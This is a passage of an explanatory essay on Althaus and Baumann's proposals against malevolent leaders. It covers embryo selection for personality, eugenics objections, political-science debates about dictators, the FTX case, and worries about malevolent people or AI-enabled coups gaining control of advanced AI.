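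Althaus had defended the idea earlier, in comments under the forum post "Genetic enhancement as a cause area". Another commenter, who had written an essay on embryo selection, asked how he would deal with the poor results of genetic studies of personality. These studies search the DNA of thousands of people for common variants associated with a trait. The share of variation in personality due to common variants is often near zero. Much of the genetic influence comes from rare variants or combinations of genes, which are far harder to use for prediction.

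Althaus conceded that many of his proposals would be pointless if the usable part really were zero. He cited estimates of 11% for a questionnaire on empathy, 8.5% for agreeableness and 9.6% for conscientiousness, though a smaller study had found 0% for agreeableness and conscientiousness. He estimated that a score explaining 4% of the variation in psychopathy would let parents with ten embryos lower a child's expected psychopathy by about a fifth of a standard deviation. He guessed that a score explaining 10% would lower it by a third to a half of a standard deviation.

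A standard approximation supports the first figure and the lower end of the second. The expected change is i × √(r²/2), where r² is the share of variation that the score explains and i is how far the most extreme embryo typically lies from the average of the group, about 1.54 standard deviations for ten embryos. Dividing by two accounts for siblings differing less than strangers. The formula gives a change of 0.22 standard deviations if the score explains 4% of variation and 0.34 if it explains 10%. If every couple chose this way and ignored every other difference between their embryos, the share of children more than two standard deviations above the present average would fall from 2.3% to about 1.3% in the first case and 1.0% in the second.

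Rejecting only the embryos with the top 1% of scores would do much less. If the score explained 4% of the variation in the trait, this would prevent the birth of only about 3% of the people who would otherwise be in the top 1% for the trait. If it explained 10%, the figure would be about 6%. The same percentages of rejected embryos would have become such people, so at least 94 of every 100 would not have. One commenter on the 2020 post wondered whether a 1% cut would have included Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who might have been only in the top 10%. Even if all three were in the top 1% for malevolence, a score this weak would probably have missed them.

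Althaus's figures did not persuade the essayist. Larger studies can bring a score closer to the limit set by common variants but cannot raise that limit, and using rare variants would require much more expensive sequencing. Parents would also have to give up some of the larger gains available on other traits. Althaus then estimated a more than 50% chance that a score would explain at least 5% of the variation in agreeableness within twenty years, and a more than 15% chance that one would explain at least 10%.

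In 2026, embryo screening can still do little to influence personality. At best, selecting on a score at the 10% limit would shift a child's expected trait by about a third of a standard deviation, and a weaker score or fewer embryos would shift it by less. No clinic can tell parents that a particular embryo will become a dangerous adult. Althaus's larger numbers depended on iterated embryo selection, which is still hypothetical in humans. It would turn cells from selected embryos into eggs and sperm and repeat the process in the laboratory over several generations. He imagined two projects in 2050 that both selected for intelligence over ten generations. If one also selected against dark traits and lowered their average by one standard deviation, the other would produce about 17 times as many people with extreme dark traits.

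### Upbringing, control and eugenics

Some readers thought that the genetic proposals neglected upbringing. One argued that narcissism usually begins in childhood, and another that malevolence develops through a long history of interactions rather than through genes simply determining traits and traits determining behaviour. Althaus and Baumann replied that better parenting might be a promising cause to work on in its own right, and that early campaigns against hitting children may have made society less violent. They had also noted that severe abuse can greatly affect its victims but explains little of the variation across a population because it is rare. Future tyrants are also rare, so population averages may explain little about what made them dangerous.

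Another reader thought that who controlled genetic technology mattered more than whether bioethicists disapproved of dark traits, and expected better methods to replace any early research. Althaus and Baumann answered that bioethicists sometimes do influence policy, and that experts need decades to become influential. They shared the worry about control, and their worst case was a regime that selects against rebelliousness and independence under the name of "antisocial tendencies". Leaving the choice to parents avoids that danger, but then malevolent parents can decline to use the technology.

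These objections concern the 2020 proposals, but the association with eugenics is part of a much wider dispute about genetic enhancement. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 to mean using knowledge of heredity to improve future people. Many now associate it with forced sterilisation in the United States and Nazi Germany and with the Nazi murder of disabled people. In *Can ‘eugenics’ be defended?*, Veit, Anomaly and colleagues (2021) argue that calling a practice eugenics does not settle whether it is wrong. They distinguish coercive eugenics from liberal eugenics, which leaves decisions to parents, and point out that many people already accept prenatal tests for genetic disorders. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann also acknowledged the atrocities committed in the pursuit of a "better" kind of human, and they proposed no compulsion.

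The usual defence of liberal eugenics does not fully fit Althaus and Baumann's proposal. Parents who test for Tay-Sachs disease want to spare a child from suffering, whereas selection against malevolence mainly protects other people. In *Downside risks of genomic selection*, the blogger tsvibt distinguishes choosing an individual child's genome from eugenics, which aims to influence a population's gene pool. Althaus and Baumann would leave the choice to parents, but they aim to reduce the number of extremely malevolent people in the population.

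Other dangers on tsvibt's list apply to selection for any trait. If selection pushes a polygenic score far beyond its normal range, the score may no longer track the trait, or the same variants may damage something else. Widespread selection could also reduce genetic variety and remove unusual combinations of traits that turn out to be valuable. The essay lists possible harms, including some that its author considers unlikely. Rejecting the top 1% of scores changes so little that it would involve little of this danger, but repeated selection over ten generations could involve a great deal.

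## How important is the problem, and did effective altruists take it up?

Screening leaders and selecting embryos are worth their risks only if rulers' personalities cause much of the harm that rulers do. A commenter on *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* who knew the political science saw little reason to think so, and recommended *The Dictator's Handbook*, in which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith explain rulers' behaviour by what keeps them in power. A dictator needs the loyalty of a small group, such as generals or party officials, and can buy it at everyone else's expense, whereas a democratic leader needs millions of votes, which are cheaper to win with roads and schools that everybody can use. On this view, kind and cruel rulers who depended on the same supporters would have to behave in much the same way to stay in power.

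### Torture, purges and incentives

The commenter's main example was torture, which is more common in dictatorships that allow several parties than in those that don't. This pattern makes more sense if rulers use torture to police dissent. When the law permits some opposition, people test its limits and the government tortures those who go too far, but few people dare to try when all opposition is banned. If rulers tortured people mainly because they enjoyed it, one would expect the most torture in states that ban all dissent.

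The evidence comes from a 2008 paper by the political scientist James Vreeland, which uses 967 yearly observations of 109 dictatorships between 1985 and 1996. On a five-point scale of torture, dictatorships with several legal parties averaged 3.1 and the others 2.8. A researcher who had begun working with Althaus replied that this supported the claim but had more limited implications than one might think. The commenter agreed, because the gap is only about 0.3 standard deviations and a dictator's personality could still explain much of the variation.

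Vreeland's test statistic (t = 4.44) implies that party law accounts for about 2% of the variation in the scores. The other 98% includes the effects of civil wars, poverty, other institutions and scoring errors, as well as any effect of personality. The 2% estimate is less certain than it would be with 967 independent observations, because the data count the same regime again in successive years. The data also start in 1985, so they don't cover Hitler, Stalin or Mao.

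The commenter made a similar argument about purges. Dictators often guard against coups by rotating or killing officers and by setting up rival forces, such as the SS in Germany or the Revolutionary Guard in Iran. Because so many dictators do this, a purge is weak evidence of an unusual character. The commenter counted Saddam Hussein as the fifth Iraqi leader in 21 years to take power in a coup, and argued that a fifth leader has either learned from his predecessors' fates or won because he was already willing to kill.

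The researcher answered that moving officers around is very different from shooting them. The researcher added that many people would resign or flee before they killed their colleagues, and many more would never seek a post that might require it. The commenter granted that some leaders do step down when their supporters desert them, and called this strong evidence that personality matters. The commenter had said from the start that coup-proofing can't explain violence against ordinary people, who made up most of the victims of Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

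The two positions are compatible. Incentives explain why people in some offices benefit from killing, and personality helps explain who wants those offices. If so, a ruler's character matters most while others are still choosing the ruler. The commenter thought research on malevolence would be more useful in Cuba's politburo than in Saudi Arabia, where Mohammed bin Salman had already secured his position. After Stalin died, his colleagues removed Beria, the head of the secret police, and Khrushchev became leader.

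### How strongly does politics favour malevolent people?

Another commenter assumed that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all belonged to the most malevolent 1% of people. If power fell to people at random, the chance of this would be one in a million, so the commenter thought something was wrong with the model. Someone replied that malevolent people might be far more likely than others to win power.

Suppose that 1% of people have extreme traits and that each of them is k times as likely as anyone else to become a leader. The share of leaders with extreme traits is then 0.01k / (0.01k + 0.99). If k is 99, half of all leaders have extreme traits, and the chance that three randomly chosen leaders all have them is 1 in 8. If k is 9, about 8% of leaders have them, and the chance that all three do is about 1 in 1,700.

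But these three became the standard examples because so many people died under their rule. With k at 9, about 17 of every 200 autocrats would have extreme traits, and if such traits make atrocities more likely, it would be unsurprising to find the three worst records among those 17. The three can't show how much more likely, because they are known for their death tolls. To estimate that, a historian would also have to count the malevolent rulers who killed few people and the ordinary ones who killed many.

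The following hypothetical figures show how much depends on the answer. They give the share of all atrocities that would not have happened if leaders with extreme traits had behaved like other leaders.

| Times likelier to win power (k) | Leaders with extreme traits | Atrocities avoided if such leaders are 3 times as likely to commit them | Atrocities avoided if 10 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
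| 1 | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 9 | 8% | 14% | 43% |
| 99 | 50% | 50% | 82% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Althaus and Baumann cited a 2020 study by Nai and Toros in which experts gave politicians with autocratic tendencies significantly higher Dark Triad scores than they gave the average politician, but noted that the experts might be biased. The commenter who did the one-in-a-million calculation said Lenin and Deng Xiaoping didn't seem to have dark traits, and doubted that Stalin and Mao were even in the top 10% for sadism by the standards of the violent peasant societies they came from. Such judgments are easy to dispute, since Lenin, for example, called for a bloody war of extermination.

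Institutions also affect k. Althaus gave the example of nineteenth-century child labour, when a factory owner who refused on principle to employ children presumably went bankrupt more often than one who employed them. A law against child labour removes that advantage without anyone having to test owners for malevolence. Althaus and Baumann also noted in a footnote that under hereditary monarchy or selection by lot, rulers are as likely to be malevolent as everybody else. That would make k equal to 1, which might be better than fierce competition if competition favours the ruthless.

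### Political reform and Althaus's change of emphasis

The commenter on British government who thought Althaus and Baumann had given up on politics too quickly objected in particular to the word "crowded", saying it was a bit like calling AI safety crowded because many companies are developing AI. The commenter argued for electing parties rather than leaders, pointing out that Conservative members of parliament could replace Boris Johnson at any time if they thought him unfit to lead, while Republicans could not do the same to Donald Trump. (Johnson did resign in 2022, after dozens of his ministers had quit.) Other suggestions included a second chamber, independent regulators and limits on emergency powers.

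Another reader wondered whether the problem is less important in modern democracies, where courts, elections and a free press may already prevent malevolent leaders from doing much harm. Althaus thought there was still room for improvement, but agreed that stable democracies would gain much less from many of his proposals. He also strongly supported structural reforms, which he wrote "overall seem more promising to me". He and Baumann had looked elsewhere because not everyone is well placed to work on politics and because they hoped to find easier gains where fewer people were looking. Their case for working on personality could therefore hold even if personality isn't the main cause of atrocities, but only if the neglected measures work, and the difficulties with testing and embryo selection count heavily against that.

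In a later comment praising Kelsey Piper's reporting on OpenAI, Althaus said he had become more pessimistic about technology-centred or "galaxy-brained" measures against malevolence and more optimistic about "down-to-earth" ones. He mentioned investigative journalism, prizes or legal funds for whistleblowers, and workshops on how to recognise malevolent traits and what to do about them. He added that acting on such knowledge takes courage and social skill, which he didn't consider strengths of most effective altruists.

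A reader doubted that journalism would achieve much, citing Achen and Bartels's *Democracy for Realists*, which argues that voters follow group loyalties and react to recent economic conditions. Althaus agreed that most do, but pointed out that a few per cent of voters decide many elections. He expected reporting to have the most effect before a party has rallied around its candidate. The earlier suggestion about Cuba also aims at the period when the people who choose a leader can still change their minds.

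In another comment, Althaus described a general mistake of going "all out on neglectedness" and working on the most fringe topics imaginable. He thought he had done this himself, and his examples included the ethics of creating universes in a laboratory, but not malevolence. Still, neglectedness had been one of his main reasons in 2020 for focusing on personality rather than ideology and political reform.

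### Career advice, citations and FTX

80,000 Hours took up the problem within two months, including malevolent actors in a June 2020 list of problems beyond its main priorities. By 2022 it rated them a "potential highest priority area", and the rating is now "Sometimes recommended". 80,000 Hours says that work on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer good opportunities than for its top priorities. In its profile of the problem, it sets out the argument about the Dark Tetrad and suggests making non-malevolence a condition of political office. This is real uptake of the idea, but the profile is short and "exploratory", and 80,000 Hours also says there has been very little work on the topic.

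By May 2025 roughly a hundred forum posts and comments linked to the 2020 post, counting twice some that appeared on two sites. The number is a poor guide to the post's influence, because many of the links are in reading lists, newsletters, fundraising appeals and fellowship announcements, which can point readers to the post without using its argument.

In April 2024, Jamie Harris wrote that he and many others had been impressed by the post but that he hadn't seen much progress since. He noted that Stefan Torges, whom Althaus and Baumann had thanked for comments on their draft, considered malevolence easier to work on than other s-risks. Torges's reasons were that the problem is already familiar, outsiders might support the work, and researchers can get some feedback on whether they are succeeding. If Torges is right, the limited progress is harder to explain. One possible reason is that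 the most distinctive proposal, the manipulation-proof test, was also the hardest to carry out.

Some of the clearest cases of people applying the idea came after FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Several comments in discussions of the collapse linked to the 2020 post. A year later, nine days after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, Spencer Greenberg, who posts as spencerg, published an essay with three theories of how Bankman-Fried could have committed the crimes. Greenberg was puzzled because Bankman-Fried seemed to believe deeply in effective altruism, yet nearly everyone else in the movement condemned what he did.

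In one online exchange about Bankman-Fried, a commenter recommended never attributing to ideals what selfishness can explain. Another replied that Bankman-Fried had been nearly obsessed with effective altruist ideas long before they could have benefited him much. This commenter added that a person can sincerely hold those ideals and also have dark traits, so Bankman-Fried's sincerity wouldn't imply that almost anyone with the same principles might have committed the same fraud.

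This conclusion is convenient for effective altruists because it shifts some of the blame from their ideas to one man's character, but it could still be true. Harris, however, thought it plausible that effective altruism disproportionately attracts people with at least some malevolent traits, in which case the movement couldn't treat Bankman-Fried as an isolated case. The case also divides people the way the argument about dictators does. John Ray, who took charge of FTX in bankruptcy, told the court that he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. Ordinary accounting and an independent board might have stopped the fraud whatever Bankman-Fried's character, though it took a certain kind of person to build a company that size without them.

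### Malevolent control of AI

Jim Buhler made the most direct attempt to develop the longtermist side of the argument. In May 2023, after a few weeks of reading, he proposed a set of research questions about malevolent control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He thought most work on governing AI dealt with careless developers. Relying on Althaus and Baumann's evidence about power, he argued that malevolent people are more likely to seek control of AGI. He also argued that they are more likely to make its goals permanent, whereas someone with altruistic aims would probably want a system that later generations could correct.

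Buhler also argued that keeping malevolent people away from AGI would help even if nobody learns to make AI reliably follow human intentions. He reasoned that a small error in giving a system good values might destroy most of the good it could do, while a system meant to have Hitler's values could still be terrible despite a small error. He acknowledged that ordinary security would stop many malevolent people, that accidents could be just as bad, and that publicity might inspire somebody to misuse AGI, and he ended up "quite uncertain". He also doubted that the Dark Tetrad was the right list of traits, since spite or stubborn pride might be as dangerous as psychopathy in a race to build AGI. He was still working on the subject in 2025, when he published two posts about sadism.

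Althaus made a similar argument in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, a note from February 2024. Some longtermists hope that humanity will use advanced AI to think carefully for a long time about what to value. Althaus worried that malevolent people and ideological fanatics would refuse to change their minds, and that both might want others to suffer. A year earlier, he had suggested screening the people who rate chatbots' answers during training, in case the systems pick up some of the raters' traits. OpenAI already selected its raters through a trial and gave them a 17-page manual, so a short questionnaire would add little cost. But Althaus admitted that he had almost no expertise in the field, and pointed out that psychopaths and sadists are probably too rare among raters to have much influence.

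He also disagreed with Stephen Clare, who had estimated for 80,000 Hours that the chance of a totalitarian regime ruling the world forever is about 1 in 30,000. Clare multiplied three guesses: a 10% chance that AI gives somebody a decisive advantage, a 3% chance that whoever gets it is a totalitarian state, and a 1% chance that the state then makes its rule permanent. Althaus thought it much more likely, perhaps above 1%, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would permanently control some sizeable part of humanity's future and cause enormous suffering there. Much of the difference arises because they estimated different outcomes, and keeping part of the world is easier than conquering all of it. Neither estimate shows how much of the risk comes from a ruler's personality.

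### From malevolence to fanaticism

Althaus later took up fanatical ideology, which he and Baumann had set aside in 2020 as too crowded. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which was online by February 2026, defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors and names fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities. The paper calls these classifications uncertain and notes, for instance, that the Second World War could have been counted as one event instead of three.

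The essay now treats leaders' personalities as one cause alongside political instability, inequality and historical grievances. It says the leaders of fanatical movements were often malignant narcissists, but their followers were frequently ordinary people looking for meaning. Excluding malevolent candidates would do nothing about the followers, who might find another leader.

A doctoral student in sociology from Indonesia objected that the essay focused on the danger from zealots and overlooked the danger from worldviews that seem rational and benevolent. The student cited the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which the United States encouraged while presenting itself as the defender of freedom. Althaus replied that the killings were among the worst atrocities of the century, but blamed a fanatical anti-communism that violated liberal principles. Another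 reader compared this to Marxists who say that Stalin wasn't a real communist. Althaus answered that liberal democracies have to hide such actions from their own legislatures and press, and can correct themselves once the truth comes out. This answer relies on institutions, as did an objection in 2020 that was inspired by political scientists' work.

According to the essay, measures concerning AI are likely to do the most good, including better information security and the prevention of AI-enabled coups. The 80,000 Hours page on malevolent actors links to an interview with the researcher Tom Davidson about such coups. Until now, anyone seizing a country has needed soldiers and officials willing to obey. If AI systems could do their work, a very small group might take power without them.

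The same change would weaken the argument of *The Dictator's Handbook*. Rulers who don't need generals don't have to pay them or fear that they will switch sides. With fewer people to satisfy, a ruler's own wishes would determine more of what happens, so a ruler's personality could matter more than Stalin's did. But it doesn't follow that screening is the best response. Safeguards that stop anyone from using AI to seize power would also stop malevolent people, without anyone having to identify them first.

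### Money, staff and readers outside the movement

It is unclear how much funding the problem received in 2025 and 2026, or how many people were paid to work on it. In 2024, Harris suggested that researchers apply to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Long-Term Future Fund or Polaris Ventures, and said that the Global Risk Behavioral Lab was hiring, but he didn't report any grants. Interest on the forum seems to have declined. The 2020 post has about 350 points from readers' votes, *What is malevolence?* has 109, and Buhler's two 2025 posts have 20 and 11. However, votes also depend on an author's reputation and on how many people visit the site.

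The sociology student, who criticized the later essay on fanaticism, is the clearest example of a critic arguing from outside the movement's usual literature. Political scientists and psychologists study the character of leaders, and one commenter pointed Althaus and Baumann to a small economics literature on "political selection", which examines how institutions affect the kinds of people who gain power. But that research began before the 2020 post and doesn't depend on it, so it is evidence that academics take the question seriously, not that they got it from Althaus and Baumann.
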